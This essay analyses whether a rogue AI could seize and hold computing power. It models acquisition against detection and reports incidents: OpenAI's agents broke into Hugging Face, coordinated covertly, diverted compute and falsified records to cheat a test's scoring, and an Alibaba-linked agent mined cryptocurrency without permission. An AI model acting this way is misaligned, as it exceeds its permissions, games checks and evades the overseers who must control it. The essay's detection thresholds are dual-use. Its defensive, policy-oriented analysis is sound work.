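People argued about this online long before anyone had trained a large model over the Internet. One participant objected that splitting a computation among many machines is hard and soon brings diminishing returns, because the machines spend more and more time synchronising. Eventually, adding another machine creates more overhead than useful work. The participant said this was why companies like Google spent so much on custom data centres.

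Covenant-72B's figures allow a rough test. Its 20 peers did 20 minutes of computing each per round, or 24,000 seconds in total. Every peer then downloaded every other peer's update, which took 70 seconds, or 3.5 for each peer. If that time grows in proportion to the number of peers, N peers could finish the same round in

T(N) = 24,000/N + 3.5N seconds

A round is shortest with about 83 peers, when it takes just under ten minutes. Going from 20 peers to about four times as many would therefore make training a little over twice as fast, and adding any more would slow it down. With 1,000 peers, a round would take almost an hour, nearly three times as long as with 20.

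The objection is therefore correct for a fixed task and this way of sharing updates, but not in general. If a central machine combined the updates first, each peer could download one average instead of hundreds of separate files. The peers could also do more work between exchanges. The loss from training apart would remain, but on Epoch AI's figures it would take a growing share of the gain, never all of it.

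Another participant replied that the AI could be a society of many minds, like a human organisation, rather than a single mind. People coordinate by talking, which carries at most a few thousand bits a second, and the Internet is many thousands of times faster. The figures for language models support this. A copy that writes 74 tokens a second produces text at only about 2,400 bits a second, so one home connection could carry the output of some 25,000 copies.

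But the copies would also have to read what the others wrote. If 20,000 copies each wrote 74 tokens a second, they would produce about 1.5 million tokens a second, far more than any one copy could read. They would need to divide up the work and summarise it for one another, as people in large organisations do. The objector similarly argued that human organisations would not become 400,000 times as effective if their members could communicate 400,000 times as fast.

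The reply also assumed that a complete superhuman mind would fit on one gaming computer. Its author, writing years earlier, expected human-level AI to need roughly one graphics card of 2020. The best gaming cards of that year had 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed 27-billion-parameter model like the one that broke into servers and copied itself in Palisade's tests. That model is capable but well short of the leading ones, which need far more memory. Many such copies working together could still do a lot of research in parallel.

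The reply accepted that the difficulty of dividing up work limits very fast takeoffs, and described the scenario as more modest. In it, the AI starts with home computers and soon earns enough to build its own data centres. It would need those, or someone else's, to train a successor too large for a single server.

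## Would the acquisition be noticed and stopped in time?

Training a large successor on scattered machines would take months, so the AI would have to keep its computers for that long. Less ambitious work also takes time. Suppose an AI running on 32 H100s seizes the equivalent of 36,000 H100s and loses them all after ten days. If its speed rises in proportion to compute, it completes about 30 of Yudkowsky's fifty years of work in that time. If speed rises as compute to the power 0.45, it completes about eight months of the work, and with an exponent of 0.25, about two months. Ten days of access would therefore achieve little unless speed rises almost in proportion to compute.

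### What a large haul leaves behind

Somebody pays for every machine an AI uses, and a person who pays and gets nothing in return has a reason to investigate. If an AI ran 100 H100s on a stolen cloud account, an owner who checked only the monthly invoice would find the theft after 15 days on average, after it had cost more than $100,000. Many owners would find it sooner, because the provider might ask about the sudden change in usage or the account might reach its quota.

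Stolen accelerators in a data centre leave different evidence. At two kilowatts each, 36,000 of them draw about 72 megawatts, as much as a small town. The operator would notice that increase if the chips had been idle, but most chips are already busy, so missing capacity is more likely to be noticed than extra power use. Customers complain when their jobs slow down or fail. The owner also has a financial reason to investigate, because a server with eight H100s earns about $570 a day in rent.

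Network traffic can also reveal what an agent is doing, as it did when an experimental agent at a team linked to Alibaba mined cryptocurrency without permission. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) reports that the team received a burst of security alerts about its training servers and saw traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as an ordinary security incident and discovered only later that its own agent was responsible.

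Owners monitor household devices the least closely. Few people would investigate a TV box that runs hot and responds slowly, because cheap ones often do that anyway. An AI could therefore expect to keep weak machines much longer than strong ones. But even two million of these boxes do far less computing than a few hundred accelerators at a business that checks its bill closely.

Rented machines are a separate case because the seller knows about the customer and wants the business. If the customer passes the seller's ordinary checks and keeps paying, there is no victim to complain. To stop the rental, someone would have to work out that the customer was an AI acting for itself and then decide that this was a reason to cut it off.

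### A race between taking and losing machines

Let N be the number of machines an AI holds. It adds machines at a rate a, in proportion to what it already has, and loses them at a rate d. Then

dN/dt = (a − d) · N

and its holdings grow if a is larger than d. With a doubling time of three days, in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate for household devices, a is ln 2 / 3, or about 0.23 a day. If the AI loses each machine after ten days on average, d is 0.1 a day.

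| Average time before the AI loses a machine | What happens to its holdings | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Never loses one | Double every 3 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | Double every 3.5 days | 35 days |
| 10 days | Double every 5.3 days | 53 days |
| 5 days | Double every 22 days | 7 months |
| 4.3 days | Stay level | Never |
| 2 days | Halve every 2.6 days | Never |

Removal makes little difference until it is about as fast as the growth. If defenders cut the average time to removal from 30 days to ten, they delay the thousandfold increase by less than three weeks. Cutting it from ten days to five delays the increase by more than five months, and cutting it below 4.3 days stops the growth. In general, the break-even time is about 1.44 times the doubling time (the doubling time divided by ln 2).

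Defenders would have much less time to stop a faster AI. An AI that doubled its holdings every 54 minutes, the pace of Palisade's chain of prepared machines, would keep growing unless it lost each machine within 78 minutes on average. An AI probably couldn't spread nearly that fast on the open Internet, but a defence that depends on people reading alerts the next morning would fail against anything close to that pace.

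The equation treats each loss as independent, but one discovery often leads to others. When one victim identifies a flaw, the software's maker can fix it for everybody, and a provider that recognises one fraudulent account can search for others like it. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each day that somebody uncovers the whole operation and shuts it down. The AI then has about a one-in-three chance of lasting the 53 days it needs to grow a thousandfold. If the daily chance of discovery and shutdown is 10 per cent, the AI's chance of lasting that long is less than one in 200.

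Larger operations are also easier to find. Suppose d starts at 0.1 a day and rises by 0.01 for every thousand machines the AI holds. Growth would then stop at about 13,000 machines, where the AI loses machines as fast as it gains them. Nobody knows how steeply the real risk of discovery rises with size, but any such rise would limit how much an AI could hold.

### How quickly have people noticed?

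The best-documented test of whether such activity would be discovered is an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. While taking a hacking test, the agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes no attempt to obtain computers to run copies of themselves. None of the seven questions METR agreed to investigate concerned such an attempt.

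The time to discovery depends on which event starts the clock and who was looking.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get deep into Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access, 13 July | 2 days |
| The main phase of the attack begins, 8 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents, 20 July | 12 days |
| An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the Internet, late May | OpenAI identifies its own agents, 20 July | About 8 weeks |

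In the race model with a three-day doubling time, an AI's holdings would shrink if it lost each machine after an average of two days, but would double every 4.7 days if it kept each one for an average of 12 days. If it lost no machines and could find enough new ones, its holdings would grow more than 400,000-fold in eight weeks.

The two-day figure makes Hugging Face's response look more decisive than it may have been. METR found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, but could not establish why. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

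Hugging Face did find the intrusion itself, though. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the company credited a system that looks for unusual behaviour in its infrastructure and connects signals that many teams would dismiss as noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

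OpenAI had more information and took longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. When the agents' heavy activity caused an outage on 4 July, the responders did not know what another team had seen in May. They fixed the immediate problem and the tests resumed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI learned three days later that its own agents were the attackers.

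Better monitoring might have shortened the delay. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it tested them on an attack it already understood. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the alarm sounds promptly, that is fast enough even for an AI that doubles every 54 minutes.

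It isn't clear whether an AI seeking computers would be easier or harder to find than these agents. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, got in each other's way and overloaded a service that OpenAI's staff used, all of which made them easier to notice. They also weren't hiding from people. In the cases METR saw, agents that wanted to alter their records were trying to fool the test's automatic scoring. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained falsified actions, all of them small trials. An AI that tried to deceive human investigators might leave less reliable evidence.

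The incident also shows how an agent can gain computing power without taking any machines. OpenAI found that its agents pooled the computing power of test runs that were meant to be separate, and that some abandoned their own tasks to help with shared projects. A coordinator that persuaded hundreds of other agents to work for it would gain a lot of computing power that its developer had approved for something else. The bill and the power draw would look normal, so the developer would have to detect the diversion from what the agents were doing.

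### Could agents keep a hidden operation going?

METR had examined this possibility before the attack. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them.

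METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring.

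In the race model, an AI needs to succeed only once to start a deployment, but a robust deployment must keep d low while people try to raise it. METR judged that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start a deployment but not make it robust. It also expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The July attack fits this forecast reasonably well, since the agents kept up unapproved activity for days and OpenAI, which ran them, was slow to understand it. But the agents were still running as part of tests that OpenAI had launched, and OpenAI began stopping those tests on the day its alarm went off.

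METR acknowledges some weaknesses in how the assessment was set up. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and all of them could remove private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider especially relevant. These conditions make the report more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it, though METR stands by its conclusions.

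Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. OpenAI's record supports this concern, because the company's main failure was that it did not connect the signs it had.

### Breaking in and getting away

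Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four types of incident that news reports about "rogue AI" often treat alike as escapes: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He thinks the first two have already happened and uses the Hugging Face attack as his main example. The other two are still hypothetical, though he thinks they may be close.

An agent that breaks into another company's server can read files and run commands there while the model still runs on its developer's accelerators. If the developer ends the run, the agent stops, however many outside systems it has entered. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, and METR's investigators could not query it even from inside the company.

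A lasting escape would require a working copy on machines that the developer doesn't control, with enough memory for the model and a way to replace machines as their owners reclaim them. The outcome depends on how a compares with d only once those conditions are met. Palisade's Qwen models set up working copies of themselves on other machines, but the researchers owned or rented those machines and could switch them off. Nobody has yet reported an AI that did this on strangers' computers and kept going.

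Sourbut points out that ordinary break-ins cost the world trillions of dollars a year and that society largely manages them, mostly by finding and fixing weaknesses at least as fast as attackers find them. That gives some reason for optimism about a. Each fix reduces the number of machines an AI can take, so its growth should slow as it runs out of easy targets, even if it is never caught.

### Rules on who can use the chips

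Governments could slow an AI down by controlling access to compute. American rules on advanced chips were still changing in late 2026. Lawmakers and officials have designed such controls mostly to keep chips from foreign rivals, so the controls are only partly suited to a self-directed AI.

Cloud companies could become legally required to run know-your-customer checks. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them for foreign customers. The proposal would also have made providers report foreigners who used their machines to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such checks would slow an AI that rents computing power, because every new account takes time and needs a plausible customer. They do nothing about machines an AI has hijacked, because the registered customer is real and doesn't know about the hijacking.

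Governments wrote export controls for goods that cross borders, which leaves a gap when a foreign customer uses a chip in Texas remotely. The US House of Representatives first passed a bill to close this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, in September 2024. Such a law would leave some buyers with fewer sellers to choose from, but it would not affect an AI using an American customer's account.

Location checks would reveal whether a chip is where its owner says it is. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, was meant to require them for exported chips. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds of the server's request cannot have come from more than 500 kilometres away. This would expose a chip smuggled to another continent, but a hijacked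 chip would pass because it is still where its owner put it.

The measures could be more useful after an AI has been discovered than before. A government with records of where the large clusters were and who was renting them could contact the operators within hours. Without those records, it would have to find the operators first, and in the race model the AI doubles its holdings every 5.3 days during the search.

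### Could anyone shut down every copy?

People who expect containment to work can point out that five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a few decisions could shut down much of it. Those companies have security staff and can cut power to a building. The leading models also need hundreds of gigabytes of memory or more, which rules out nearly all unmonitored computers.

The opposite view is that defenders have to find every copy of the AI, because it needs only one to survive. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* illustrates this with a role-playing exercise in Washington, D.C., based on the AI 2027 scenario. The AI went rogue so obviously that the players shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers. But securing everything took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed that it would probably find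 a way to expand again.

The exercise is evidence of what informed people find plausible, not of what would happen. It was based on the assumption that a superintelligent system could run on "a few computers here and there", which is in doubt. If the system needed a rack of accelerators, there would be far fewer places to hide it, and the owner of each might notice the equipment being used or the higher electricity bill.

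Still, the race model supports part of the argument. If defenders remove all but a share s of the AI's machines and nothing else changes, the AI needs

ln(1/s) / (a − d)

days to recover. With a three-day doubling time and an average of ten days before each loss, a raid that removes 99 per cent of the machines sets the AI back by 35 days. Removing 99.9 per cent sets it back by 53. Chance could finish off a very small remnant, but not reliably. A single remaining machine has a 43 per cent chance of disappearing without lasting successors, and with five machines the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent.

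Botnets have recovered from severe losses. In January 2021 police in several countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that had infected more than a million computers, but it was active again by November. An AI might rebuild its own network without people, but the people who rebuilt Emotet took ten months, much longer than the model would predict.

The model assumes that nothing else changes, which is probably too pessimistic. Defenders learn from a raid what to look for, and owners fix the weaknesses that let the AI in. Suppose that after the raid the AI's doubling time, not counting losses, rises from three days to six, while it still keeps each machine for ten days on average. Recovering from a 99.9 per cent loss then takes about 15 months instead of 53 days. If defenders also cut that average to eight days, the AI's holdings shrink to nothing.

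Even a winning defence takes time. If an AI with 2 million machines kept each one for an average of two days, it would still take about 54 days to fall to its last machine. Open-weight models are harder still to stop, because anyone can download the weights again after the last running copy is gone.

An AI could survive by staying small, but then it wouldn't have the computing power it set out to acquire. Each new machine adds another owner who might notice. The AI could run on a few neglected computers and wait until better hardware became common. But to improve itself much faster, it would need thousands of accelerators, and it would have to keep them while their owners looked for the missing capacity.
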